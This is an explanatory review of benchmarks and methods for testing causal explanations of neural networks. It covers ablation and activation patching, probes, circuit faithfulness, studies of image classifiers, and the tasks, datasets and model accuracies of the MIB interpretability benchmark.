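# Benchmarks for causal explanations of what happens inside trained neural networks

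## What a causal explanation of a network claims, and how it can be tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. For example, when a language model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", researchers want to know which of its internal parts produce that answer. They give a causal explanation when they name those parts, or a quantity that some part represents, and claim that the behaviour depends on them. Anyone with access to the network can test this claim. If it is correct, changing the named parts should change the answer in a predictable way, and changing other parts should leave it the same. A benchmark for causal explanations is a fixed set of networks, inputs and scores that researchers use to run these tests and compare the methods that generate the explanations.

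### Inside a trained network

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by the network's weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which change with the input. During training, a program adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights are a very long list of numbers that stay the same for every input and come with no annotation.

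Convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition, consist largely of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Its outputs, one number per position, form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found edge detectors in the early layers and responses to more complex patterns in the deeper ones, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Averaging a filter's map gives a single number for the filter, an approach used in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018).

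Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer adds to that vector. The layer's attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, such as a name that appeared earlier and must now be repeated. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms the information at each position separately. The residual stream at any depth therefore equals the token's initial vector plus the output of every head and MLP block so far, apart from some normalisation steps that mostly rescale the sum. This makes it natural for analysts to treat each head or MLP block as a component with its own contribution. At the end, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

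### Information that is present but unused

The quickest way to connect an activation with a concept is to look for a correlation. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a sentence is true, that layer contains information about truth, but the network may not use it. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that early work largely assumed that networks use the information probes find.

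Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a small network in which a unit holds information but has no effect on the output. The network takes three numbers i, j and k and returns their sum. Its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly for every input. Yet overwriting that unit with 0 or 1,000 would leave the output at 6, because the network multiplies the unit's value by zero.

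Trained networks show the same gap in milder form. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder, which automatically breaks activations into separate features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for equally large sets of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the parent of a concept in a hierarchy was often readable from the activations of Qwen3 14B, but the directions that encoded it only weakly affected the words the model predicted. Two Llama models in the same experiments scored relatively well on both counts, so the gap varies and has to be measured in each case.

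The point is older than language models. For image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* defined a unit's class selectivity as its average activation on its favourite class minus its average on the other classes, divided by the sum of the two. A unit that fires only for cats therefore scores 1. When researchers switched units off one at a time, selectivity was a poor guide to how much overall accuracy fell. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued against using overall accuracy as the measure, and found that selectivity predicted the damage to specific classes reasonably well. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) then reported only a weak correlation, of magnitude about 0.22, even when damage was measured on the class that suffered most from each unit's removal. Some highly selective units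 were critical to one class, but many were unimportant. All three papers accepted removing the unit as the test but differed over which output to measure afterwards, a choice that every later benchmark has also had to make.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, on which evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. If certain activations in a layer predict when a model will refuse a request, researchers may claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, they may also claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They still may not claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

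### Changing an activation and watching the output

To intervene on a network, an experimenter sets an internal activation to a chosen value during a run, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and records the output. Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well. Geiger and colleagues describe them as closed and completely controlled systems, in which every quantity can be observed and manipulated.

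Suppose a network's last step computes output = 2a + b from two activations, a and b. On one input, a is 3 and b is 4, so the output is 10. On another, a is 5 and b is 1, so the output is 11.

| Run | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Second input | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| First input, a set to zero | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| First input, a set to its average over both inputs | 4 | 4 | 12 |
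| First input, a set to its value on the second input | 5 | 4 | 14 |

Changing a alone from 3 to 5 raises the output from 10 to 14, so the weight of a is 2. Someone who saw only the two ordinary runs might infer a weight of 0.5, because the output rose by 1 when a rose by 2. That estimate is wrong because b fell at the same time.

The last three rows show the common forms of ablation, an intervention that removes the information in a component by replacing its activation. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and counterfactual ablation with its value on a second, paired input, called the counterfactual input. The two inputs usually differ in one respect and have different correct answers. Counterfactual ablation is also known as activation patching. The three replacements in the table changed the output by −6, +2 and +4, although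 a played the same role in the computation each time. An effect size therefore means little without knowing which replacement value was used.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer paired inputs to zeros or averages for most purposes. Zero has no special meaning for an activation, and an average is only slightly more principled. Both also remove all the information the component held. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the activations reflect that the text is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and zeroing a component can do damage by removing any of this information. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest fixed. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead identify the parts that handle language. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*,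 the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, add that patching gives a component only values it would actually take on some input, whereas a constant may push the network into a state that never arises in use.

Strictly, a patching result explains a difference between two inputs. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that treat the two people differently. It misses any component that registers "the answer is a country", because that component behaves the same way in both runs.

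The direction of patching also matters. One can copy an activation from the counterfactual run into the original run and see whether the behaviour breaks, or copy it from the original run into the counterfactual run and see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda use toy logic gates to show that these are different tests. If the output needs both A and B, breaking A alone destroys the behaviour, but restoring A alone has no effect because B is still wrong. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but breaking A alone has no effect. When both are needed, A holds half of the relevant information even though restoring it leaves the output unchanged, so *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts, is too quick to conclude from an unchanged output that the information was encoded elsewhere. The case where either component is enough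 also occurs in transformers, some of which contain backup heads that take over when an analyst ablates the head that normally does the job. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, which makes an important head look less than a third as important as it is.

Intervening on one activation at a time leaves a further gap. In the toy network, consider the rival formula 2a + b + (a − 3)(b − 4). Starting from the first input, the added product is zero whenever only one of the two activations changes, so the rival correctly predicts the result of every intervention on a single activation. If both activations are set to zero, however, the true formula gives 0 and the rival gives 12. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated the size of this gap for idealised straight-line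 connections. A cubic formula in two activations has ten coefficients, and single patches can determine the equivalent of seven, leaving 30% undetermined. With five activations, the undetermined share is 71.4%.

The problem was less severe in real networks. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models, single patches always picked up some sign of such interactions. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction that Kadu and colleagues had predicted showed up more than ten times as strongly (in mean square) when they patched both places together. They also directly tested one connection in a well-known circuit of GPT-2 small, and found that changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. They call that result exploratory, and it covers only one connection, but it suggests that effects measured one at a time can sometimes carry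 over to a changed network.

### Two kinds of claim

Some causal explanations claim that a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them, produces a behaviour. The natural test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour remains. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation, tested by intervention in this way, reproduces what the full network does. A circuit can be faithful even if nobody knows what any of its parts represents. A perfectly faithful circuit would behave like the whole network on the task, and a useless one would do no better than a network with every component ablated. Barez and colleagues report that a typical circuit falls in between, explaining 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

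To say that an activation carries a variable is to say that it encodes a quantity in some algorithm the network might be following, such as the carried 1 in addition. Geiger and colleagues illustrate how to test this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at a certain location and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network returns 6. An interchange intervention reruns it on that input but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the location encodes x + y, its value is now 9, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Any other output counts against the hypothesis.

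Another of their toy networks shows why neither claim can replace the other. It adds four numbers, and on the input (3, 4, 5, 2) one unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Both units equal 7, the output is 14, and zeroing either unit lowers the output to 7. The two effects are the same size, and both units belong in the circuit. Only a well-chosen swap shows that they carry different sums. When the replacement values come from the input (1, 1, 5, 2), patching the unit for the first pair lowers the output to 9, while patching the other leaves it at 14.

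Mueller and colleagues gave each claim its own track in *MIB*. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on that benchmark. In the circuit track, entrants submitted either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component. In the variable track, they submitted a location in the network and a featurizer, which maps the activations there to new coordinates in which the variable may be easier to isolate.

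### What a benchmark has to supply

A benchmark needs a network that shows the behaviour to be explained. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, answered only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions in *MIB* correctly, which leaves almost nothing to explain. The benchmark also needs inputs paired with counterfactuals, and every entrant must use the same pairs, because the counterfactual largely defines the task. If one team contrasted the Colosseum with the Louvre and another contrasted English with Italian, they would be explaining different behaviours under the same name. For the same reason, every entrant must use the same intervention. The benchmark also needs a score that combines many individual outcomes into one number.

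That number is hard to interpret without a baseline. Mueller and colleagues note that the best and worst attainable scores can rarely be known in advance for a realistic network, so they include circuits with randomly assigned importance scores as a lower baseline. Barez and colleagues recommend a similar check, ablating random components of matched size, and list missing baselines among the field's persistent problems.

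Ideally, one would compare a proposed explanation with the correct one. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the true circuit were available, one could count how many of the proposed connections belong to it and how many of its connections the method found. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the true circuit is not available. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Batson and colleagues attribute this to the fact that developers design the training process, and the network's capabilities emerge from it without anyone having planned the mechanism. One also cannot safely guess the mechanism from the task. A small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock) used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, where a person might have carried digits, and researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

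A network's weights describe its computation completely, but as a list of millions or billions of multiplications. Researchers want a much shorter description that still predicts what interventions do, and more than one may qualify. Joshi and colleagues argue that the available experiments leave a class of explanations they cannot tell apart, and that only new kinds of experiment can narrow the class. On ordinary networks, a benchmark can therefore score an explanation only by how well its predictions match the results of interventions someone has run. Checking an explanation against a known mechanism requires a network that researchers have built or specially trained to contain one, and how far a method's success on such networks carries over to ordinary ones is an open question.

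## Image classifiers as test networks

Much of the early work on causal explanation dealt with convolutional image classifiers. Researchers had already switched off single units in these networks to see what the networks could no longer do. In 2018, two groups built causal models of whole classifiers, so that a user could ask what would happen if a given part changed. Both groups were dissatisfied with heatmaps, the usual explanation at the time, which mark the pixels that most influenced a decision. A heatmap may highlight a pedestrian's head, but it can't be used to predict what the network would do if one of its filters stopped working.

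### The networks and datasets

This work often uses three datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each centred on an empty background, and even simple classifiers get well over 90% of them right. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The objects vary in pose and background, so the choice of network matters more than it does for MNIST. ImageNet, in its standard form, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them hard to tell apart, such as breeds of dog.

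The datasets also differ in what a network can use as evidence. MNIST offers only the strokes of the digit, while ImageNet photos also include things that tend to appear alongside the object. An explanation of an ImageNet network therefore has to separate the parts of the network that respond to a watch from those that respond to the wrist it is worn on.

| Network | Weights (approximate) | Images used in the studies below |
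|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 60,000 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.5 million | CIFAR-10 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | CIFAR-10, ImageNet |
| ResNet18 | 12 million | CIFAR-10, ImageNet |
| VGG-19 | 20 million in its convolutional layers | CIFAR-10, bird photographs |
| ResNet50 | 26 million | CIFAR-10, ImageNet |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 29 million | CIFAR-10, ImageNet |
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | ImageNet |
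| ViT-B | 86 million | ImageNet |

LeNet dates from the late 1980s and 1990s and has only six filters in its first layer. VGG-19 is a plain stack of 16 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. The ResNets have shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. ViT-B is a transformer that cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

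### A causal model with one variable per filter

In *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) tried to rank a classifier's filters by importance. They trained LeNet-5, VGG-19 and ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and fitted a structural causal model to each network. Such a model is a set of equations that each compute one variable from its direct causes.

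They began with a graph in which every filter is a variable and its direct causes are all the filters in the layer before. Next they had to reduce each filter's map, a grid of numbers, to a single number. They used the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, a two-by-two map with entries 3, 0, 0 and 4 becomes √(9 + 16) = 5.

They then recorded these numbers over many images. In some runs, they zeroed a random 10% of a layer's filters and recorded the effect on later layers. These runs matter because filters that always respond together cannot be told apart in ordinary data, like the activations a and b in the earlier toy network. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts each filter's number from the numbers in the previous layer. They could not use a full table of probabilities because a filter with 256 causes, each either on or off,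 would need 2^256 rows, or about 10^77.

To rank the filters, Narendra and colleagues set one variable to zero in the fitted equations, ran the dataset through them and measured how far accuracy fell. Setting a variable to zero corresponds to exactly one intervention in the network, because a norm is zero only when every entry in the grid is zero, whereas many different grids have a norm of 5. For VGG-19, they list the three most and three least important filters in each of nine convolutional layers. In the first layer, the most important are filters 15, 11 and 20, and the least important are filters 8, 55 and 10.

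How far to trust this ranking depends on how well the equations imitate the network. As a check, Narendra and colleagues classified the images with the equations alone:

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the fitted equations |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| LeNet-5 | 70.6% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 72.7% |

Only the first row supports their description of these results as satisfactory. The equations for ResNet-32 fail on at least 19.7% of images that the network gets right. One reason may be that the graph gives each filter causes only in the layer just before it, while a ResNet's shortcuts also carry signals from earlier layers. The equations for LeNet-5 are 12.4 points more accurate than the network. This is also a failure, because a good imitation would repeat the network's mistakes, and these equations get at least 12.4% of the images right where the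 network is wrong. Even for VGG-19, similar error rates can hide different errors. The network misclassifies 9.0% of images and the equations misclassify 9.8%, so they would disagree on 18.8% of the dataset if they never misclassified the same image.

Narendra and colleagues report the regression errors for each network as a whole, so readers cannot tell which layers the equations imitate badly. The mean squared error was 0.36 on average and 12.9 for the worst filter in VGG-19, and 3.44 and 307 in ResNet-32. A good average also does not guarantee that the chained equations classify well. In an earlier attempt that reduced each filter to a single bit, the best equations predicted the bits with 98.7% accuracy on average, but the chained equations classified images worse than random guessing. The researchers suspect that one bit per filter discards too much information.

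The ranking also depends on how well the fitted model predicts the effect of removing a filter. The accuracy check did not test this, because it used ordinary images with every filter intact. Two filters may each compensate for the loss of the other, for example, so that only removing both has an effect. A linear equation cannot reproduce this, because it makes the effect of removing both equal to the sum of the separate effects. The fitted model would either overstate the individual importance of at least one filter or miss the importance of the pair.

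Zeroing a filter in a fitted model thus yields a prediction about the network, which can be checked only by zeroing the same filter in the network. Narendra and colleagues plotted accuracy while removing filters in order of the variance of their responses, but they did not run this test for their final ranking. They used a surrogate to save computation, because the ablation they had in mind retrains the network after each removal. Retraining tests whether a network could learn to do without the filter, but one pass through the images with the filter zeroed is enough to test whether the present network relies on it.

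Later work took this direct approach. *CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) removes the filters of a classifier's last convolutional layer one at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. It counts a filter as causal for that prediction if the probability drops at all. Its purpose is to detect adversarial examples (images with tiny alterations designed to mislead a classifier), but the procedure is an ordinary ablation and needs no fitted model. Researchers have also ablated VGG-19 layer by layer, and the later discussion of depth covers those results.

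### Variables that people can recognise

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) looked for causal variables that mean something to people, such as "head" or "feet", whereas a ranking of filters gives only statements such as "filter 15 matters". To find these variables, they used autoencoders, small networks that translate activations into a code and then reconstruct the activations from it.

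Harradon and colleagues placed three or four autoencoders at intervals along the classifier and trained each with three aims. The reconstruction had to resemble the original activations and, more importantly, the classifier had to give nearly the same output when it ran on the reconstruction. The third aim favoured codes with few active features, each covering a smooth patch of the image. They balanced these aims by inspecting the results and adjusting until the output "seemed reasonable".

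Each coded feature is again a grid over the image. They zeroed each feature at random with probability 0.1, ran the rest of the classifier, and recorded the results. They then averaged each grid to a single number, sorted the numbers into two bins, and fitted a Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable. From this network they computed each feature's expected causal effect, which is how much fixing the feature at a value changes the probability of an output, compared with leaving the feature alone, averaged over the feature's likely values.

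Harradon and colleagues applied the method to VGG-19 on bird photographs, and to VGG-16 and a six-layer network on photographs with and without pedestrians. For VGG-16, the strongest feature had an expected effect of 0.175. A feature they describe as a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097, and one they describe as feet had 0.0007. They suggest that the visibility of feet may therefore matter little to the classifier.

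That conclusion combines effect sizes with feature names. The effect sizes come from interventions, but they are estimated through a fitted model whose predictions are not compared with the network's behaviour. The names come from looking at the images in which a feature responds most similarly. No measurement shows that the "feet" feature responds to feet and only to feet, or that no other feature also responds to them. If another feature does, feet could matter a good deal even if this feature does not. Heatmaps have the same weakness, and some look convincing even when they come from a network with random weights.

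### Cutting connections in the network itself

In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) intervened on the classifier's weights instead of using a surrogate. To test a filter or neuron, they set its outgoing connections to zero, kept all other weights fixed, and recorded the change in the network's score for a class on images of that class.

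For the digit 3 in LeNet, the procedure starts at the last hidden layer, which has 84 neurons, and cuts each neuron's connection to the output for "3". A significance test then checks whether the average effect over the images differs from zero. Neurons count as critical if their removal significantly lowers the score, and as harmful if it raises the score. The procedure then moves back one layer, where it cuts all of a neuron's connections to the critical neurons at once, keeps the new critical ones, and continues towards the input. This produces a graph for each class, and the graph for the digit 3 contains eight filters in the second convolutional layer.

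The 2023 version used a z-test, and the published version (Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, 2024) uses a t-test, both at the 5% level. About four of the 84 neurons would therefore pass by chance even if none had any effect. With enough images, even a tiny effect becomes significant, so a neuron in the graph probably has an effect, but not necessarily a large one.

To test stability, Ahmad and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times on ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Instead of cutting connections, they weakened them by multiplying the weights by random factors between roughly 0 and 0.5. Between 98% and 100% of the nodes appeared in every run. Near the output, this agreement follows from how the t-statistic is calculated. The class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, so halving the size of an intervention there halves its effect on every image.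 The average effect and its standard error both halve, which leaves their ratio, the t-statistic, unchanged. In earlier layers, where the network is no longer linear, the result does show that the exact strength of the intervention makes little difference. It does not show that different images of the same class would lead to the same graph.

To compare their graphs with heatmap methods, Ahmad and colleagues turned the graphs into heatmaps by combining the responses of the critical filters. One score measured how much a heatmap changes when slight noise is added to the image, and the graph-based heatmaps changed least for every network. The other score measured faithfulness by greying out the heatmap's highest-ranked regions one after another and tracking how fast the probability of the class falls. On faithfulness, the new method roughly tied with the best existing one, excitation backpropagation,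 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all the methods were comparable on ten ImageNet classes. The new method's clear advantage was therefore its stability under noise, although a heatmap that never changed would get a perfect score on that measure.

Both scores evaluate pictures derived from the graph, but a further experiment tested the graph itself. In the four ImageNet networks, masking less than 20% of the critical neurons for a class sharply reduced accuracy on that class. Even masking half of them affected at most 3.8% of a network's neurons on average. This is the best evidence in the study that the chosen neurons matter, because it comes from intervening on the network and testing it on images that weren't used to choose them. The evidence would be stronger if the plotted results included a curve for masking the same number of random neurons.

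### Circuits in vision models

After 2018, the direction of influence reversed, and vision research drew on automatic circuit-search methods that had matured on language models. *EXP-CAM* (2025) traces this development from ACDC, a 2023 program that rediscovered known transformer circuits by activation patching, to work by Rajaram and colleagues that extracted subnetworks for visual concepts and changed predictions by editing them. Two studies from 2026 show how far these methods have advanced and how unsettled the scoring still is.

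Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address whether a circuit survives a change of images, which the 1,000-run test left open. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they take 50 images, delete each with probability 0.6, and search for a circuit in what remains. They repeat this 1,000 times and keep only the parts that the search selects in more than 95% of runs. For a selection threshold τ and a deletion probability p, they prove that the circuit stays the same under any r additions, removals or substitutions of images, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. Here the formula gives log 0.55/log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed image. With 1,000 images per class, they could extend it to 59 changes.

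Anani and colleagues treat 3,840 channels in ResNet-101 as its parts. Each channel is the output of a filter at the end of a block, and they zero all channels outside the circuit. The full network classified 78% of the images correctly. The best circuits from an ordinary search reached 83% with 70% of the channels, and the certified circuits reached 95% with 34%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the full network scored 7% and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues conclude that their method removes channels that respond to misleading cues. Their pictures for the class "digital watch" fit this conclusion, since the discarded channels respond to hands and wrists and the retained ones to watch faces.

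The circuits might instead score well because they predict their own class whatever the image shows. Each circuit's accuracy counts only images of its own class, so a "digital watch" circuit that gave that answer for every image would score 100%. The certified circuits score 98% on ImageNet-O, which the paper describes as showing objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. No class is correct for those images, so the score is hard to explain as recognition. Running each circuit on images of other classes would show whether it predicts its own class for those too. A circuit that scores 94% where its network scores 7% is also unfaithful to that network. The gains were specific to the ResNets. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the peak accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by about two points at most.

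In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) study connections instead of channels in ViT-B and OpenCLIP, a network that matches images with text. They pair each photograph with a counterfactual version in which a program has replaced the object with plausible background. Their method, Vi-CD, goes through the connections one by one, replaces each connection's signal with its value on the object-free image, and discards the connection if the class score hardly changes. The search uses only images that the network classifies correctly, so a circuit that gives the right answer also gives the network's answer.

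On ViT-B, these circuits preserved almost all of the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. Żukowska and colleagues compared them with circuits found by edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of each patch from gradients, and by EAP-IG, a refinement that averages over several steps. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy, and EAP did little better than random selection. Vi-CD takes more computing time than either, since it has to patch every connection at least once.

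They also repeated the search 20 times per class with different sets of 128 images. Two circuits for the same class typically shared 60–80% of their combined connections. If the circuits are the same size, each shares 75–89% of its own connections with the other. Żukowska and colleagues take the variation as a sign that the network has several partly overlapping ways to do the same job, although they note that small random differences in the search can grow as it proceeds. Using more images made the circuits more consistent, so at least part of the variation comes from the sample.

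Their final experiments use circuits to change behaviour, with random connections as a control. OpenCLIP is easily misled by text and may answer "orange" when that word is written across a picture of something else. Suppressing the text signal along the circuit for this error cut the success rate of large-text attacks from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random connections had much less effect. In a second test, the network had to match photographs with captions, some of which contained inserted words for weapons. Suppressing a circuit for assault rifles lowered the rate of wrong matches from 11.7% to 5.2%, but suppressing the same number of random connections lowered it to 9.1%. About 40% of the improvement therefore had nothing to do with the particular circuit.

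Vision appears to have no shared benchmark comparable to *MIB*. Żukowska and colleagues state that other researchers had developed and tested methods for finding circuits of connections only on language models, so they had to adapt those methods and assemble the test themselves. The two 2026 studies share two authors, but one zeroes channels and the other patches connections, and they test on different images, so their scores aren't comparable. Small datasets also remain in use. Anani and colleagues point out that methods that formally prove a circuit is faithful under small changes to the input still work only on small networks and on datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

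Image classifiers are difficult test networks partly because counterfactual images are hard to make. In a sentence, one can replace a name and leave every other word unchanged. But an object in a photograph spreads over many patches, and removing it requires one program to find its outline and another to fill in the background. A shared vision benchmark would have to standardize this editing, because any trace it leaves in the image becomes part of the difference that the circuit explains.

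## Language models, tasks and paired prompts

Most benchmarks for causal explanations now test language models, partly because matched pairs are much easier to make from text than from photographs. A typical item pairs a short prompt that has one correct next token with a counterfactual prompt that has a different correct answer or none. The two prompts usually have the same number of tokens, so that patching can copy the activation at each position in one run to the same position in the other.

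### Six common tasks

| Task | Prompt | Answer | Counterfactual prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to" | Mary | The same, but Bob gives the ball | None |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 to 99 | The same, but the war starts in 1701 | 02 to 99 |
| Docstring | A Python function with the arguments load, size, files and last, then descriptions of load and size | files | The same function, then descriptions of user and context | None |
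| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | 91 | "The sum of 42 and 29 is:" | 71 |
| Multiple choice | "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?" Options: A gray, B black, C white, D pink | D | The same, but white and pink change places | C |
| ARC science questions | "How does a tiger get stripes?" Options: A environment, B food, C offspring, D parents | D | The same options, lettered D, H, M and E | E |

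Wang and colleagues introduced the indirect object identification (IOI) task to study GPT-2 small. Each prompt names two people and then repeats one as the giver, so the other must be the recipient. They found "name-mover" heads, which produce the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject), which suppress the giver's name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains that the task suits experiments because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, the model gets some prompts wrong, and there are earlier circuits to compare with.

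Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, chose their task to study how a language model does simple mathematics without explicit training. They found that the last MLP blocks of GPT-2 small raise the probability of end years later than the start year. The counterfactual prompt, which uses the start year 1701, comes from *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Because 1701 permits almost any ending, patching picks out the parts of the network that rule out the endings 02 to 32.

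In Heimersheim and Janiak's Docstring task, the model has to name the next function argument that needs a description. The network has four layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) notes that its developers released it specifically for interpretability research. It is small enough to trace by hand, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, uses a hand-made reference circuit with 37 connections. According to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the network gives the right answer only 56% of the time.

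The other three tasks belong to *MIB*, which also includes IOI. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because many researchers had studied them, and multiple choice and ARC because few had. They argue that if everyone works on the same tasks, methods may improve only on a narrow set of prompts. The multiple-choice questions state the answer before asking for it, so they test whether a model can select the right letter. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is the most realistic of the six tasks because developers also use its school science questions to evaluate models.

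### The data and models in MIB

*MIB* uses four ordinary language models: GPT-2 small (117 million weights), Qwen-2.5 0.5B (half a billion), Gemma-2 2B (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 8B (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues picked them to cover different sizes, developers and levels of ability. The next section describes a fifth model, which they trained to contain a known circuit. The track for causal variables has an extra dataset, RAVEL, about facts such as which continent a city is on.

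| Dataset | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC, easy questions | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC, challenge questions | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

Entrants use the training set to search for circuits or variables, the validation set to tune their methods and the public test set to check progress. They never see the private test set, so they upload their circuits or featurizers to an online leaderboard to get a score on it. The leaderboard stayed open after the 2025 competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

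Each of the four IOI sets has its own sentence templates, names, objects and places, so a circuit that works only for particular names should do badly on the private set. Each sum in the arithmetic task appears in six formats, four in words and two in numerals. Each multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions, so one question changes a model's accuracy by two percentage points.

Every input has a fixed list of counterfactuals, with eight for IOI, seven for arithmetic, nine for multiple choice and four for ARC. Some arithmetic counterfactuals are quite specific, such as replacing 27 + 64 with 21 + 60, which removes the carry from the ones column.

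### Which behaviours exist to be explained

Mueller and colleagues measured how often each model's most probable continuation was correct, without showing it any worked examples first:

| Model | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC easy | ARC challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% | 59% |
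| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-2 small can do IOI but almost none of the other tasks. Its 6% score on multiple choice could mean only that it fails to reply with a letter, so Mueller and colleagues compared just the probabilities of the four permitted letters. By that measure, it chose correctly 30% of the time on multiple choice and 23% on each part of ARC. These scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a multiple-choice circuit in this model would have no real ability to explain.

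On IOI, all four models score 100% on the lenient test. In the prompts behind Llama's lower score of 71%, it ranked the recipient above the giver but some other word above both, so the errors don't show that it confuses the two people. The accuracy reported for GPT-2 small also depends on how lenient the test is. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% on its IOI prompts, while *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which allows only the two names as answers, reports 463 errors in 42,584 training prompts, or about 98.9% accuracy.

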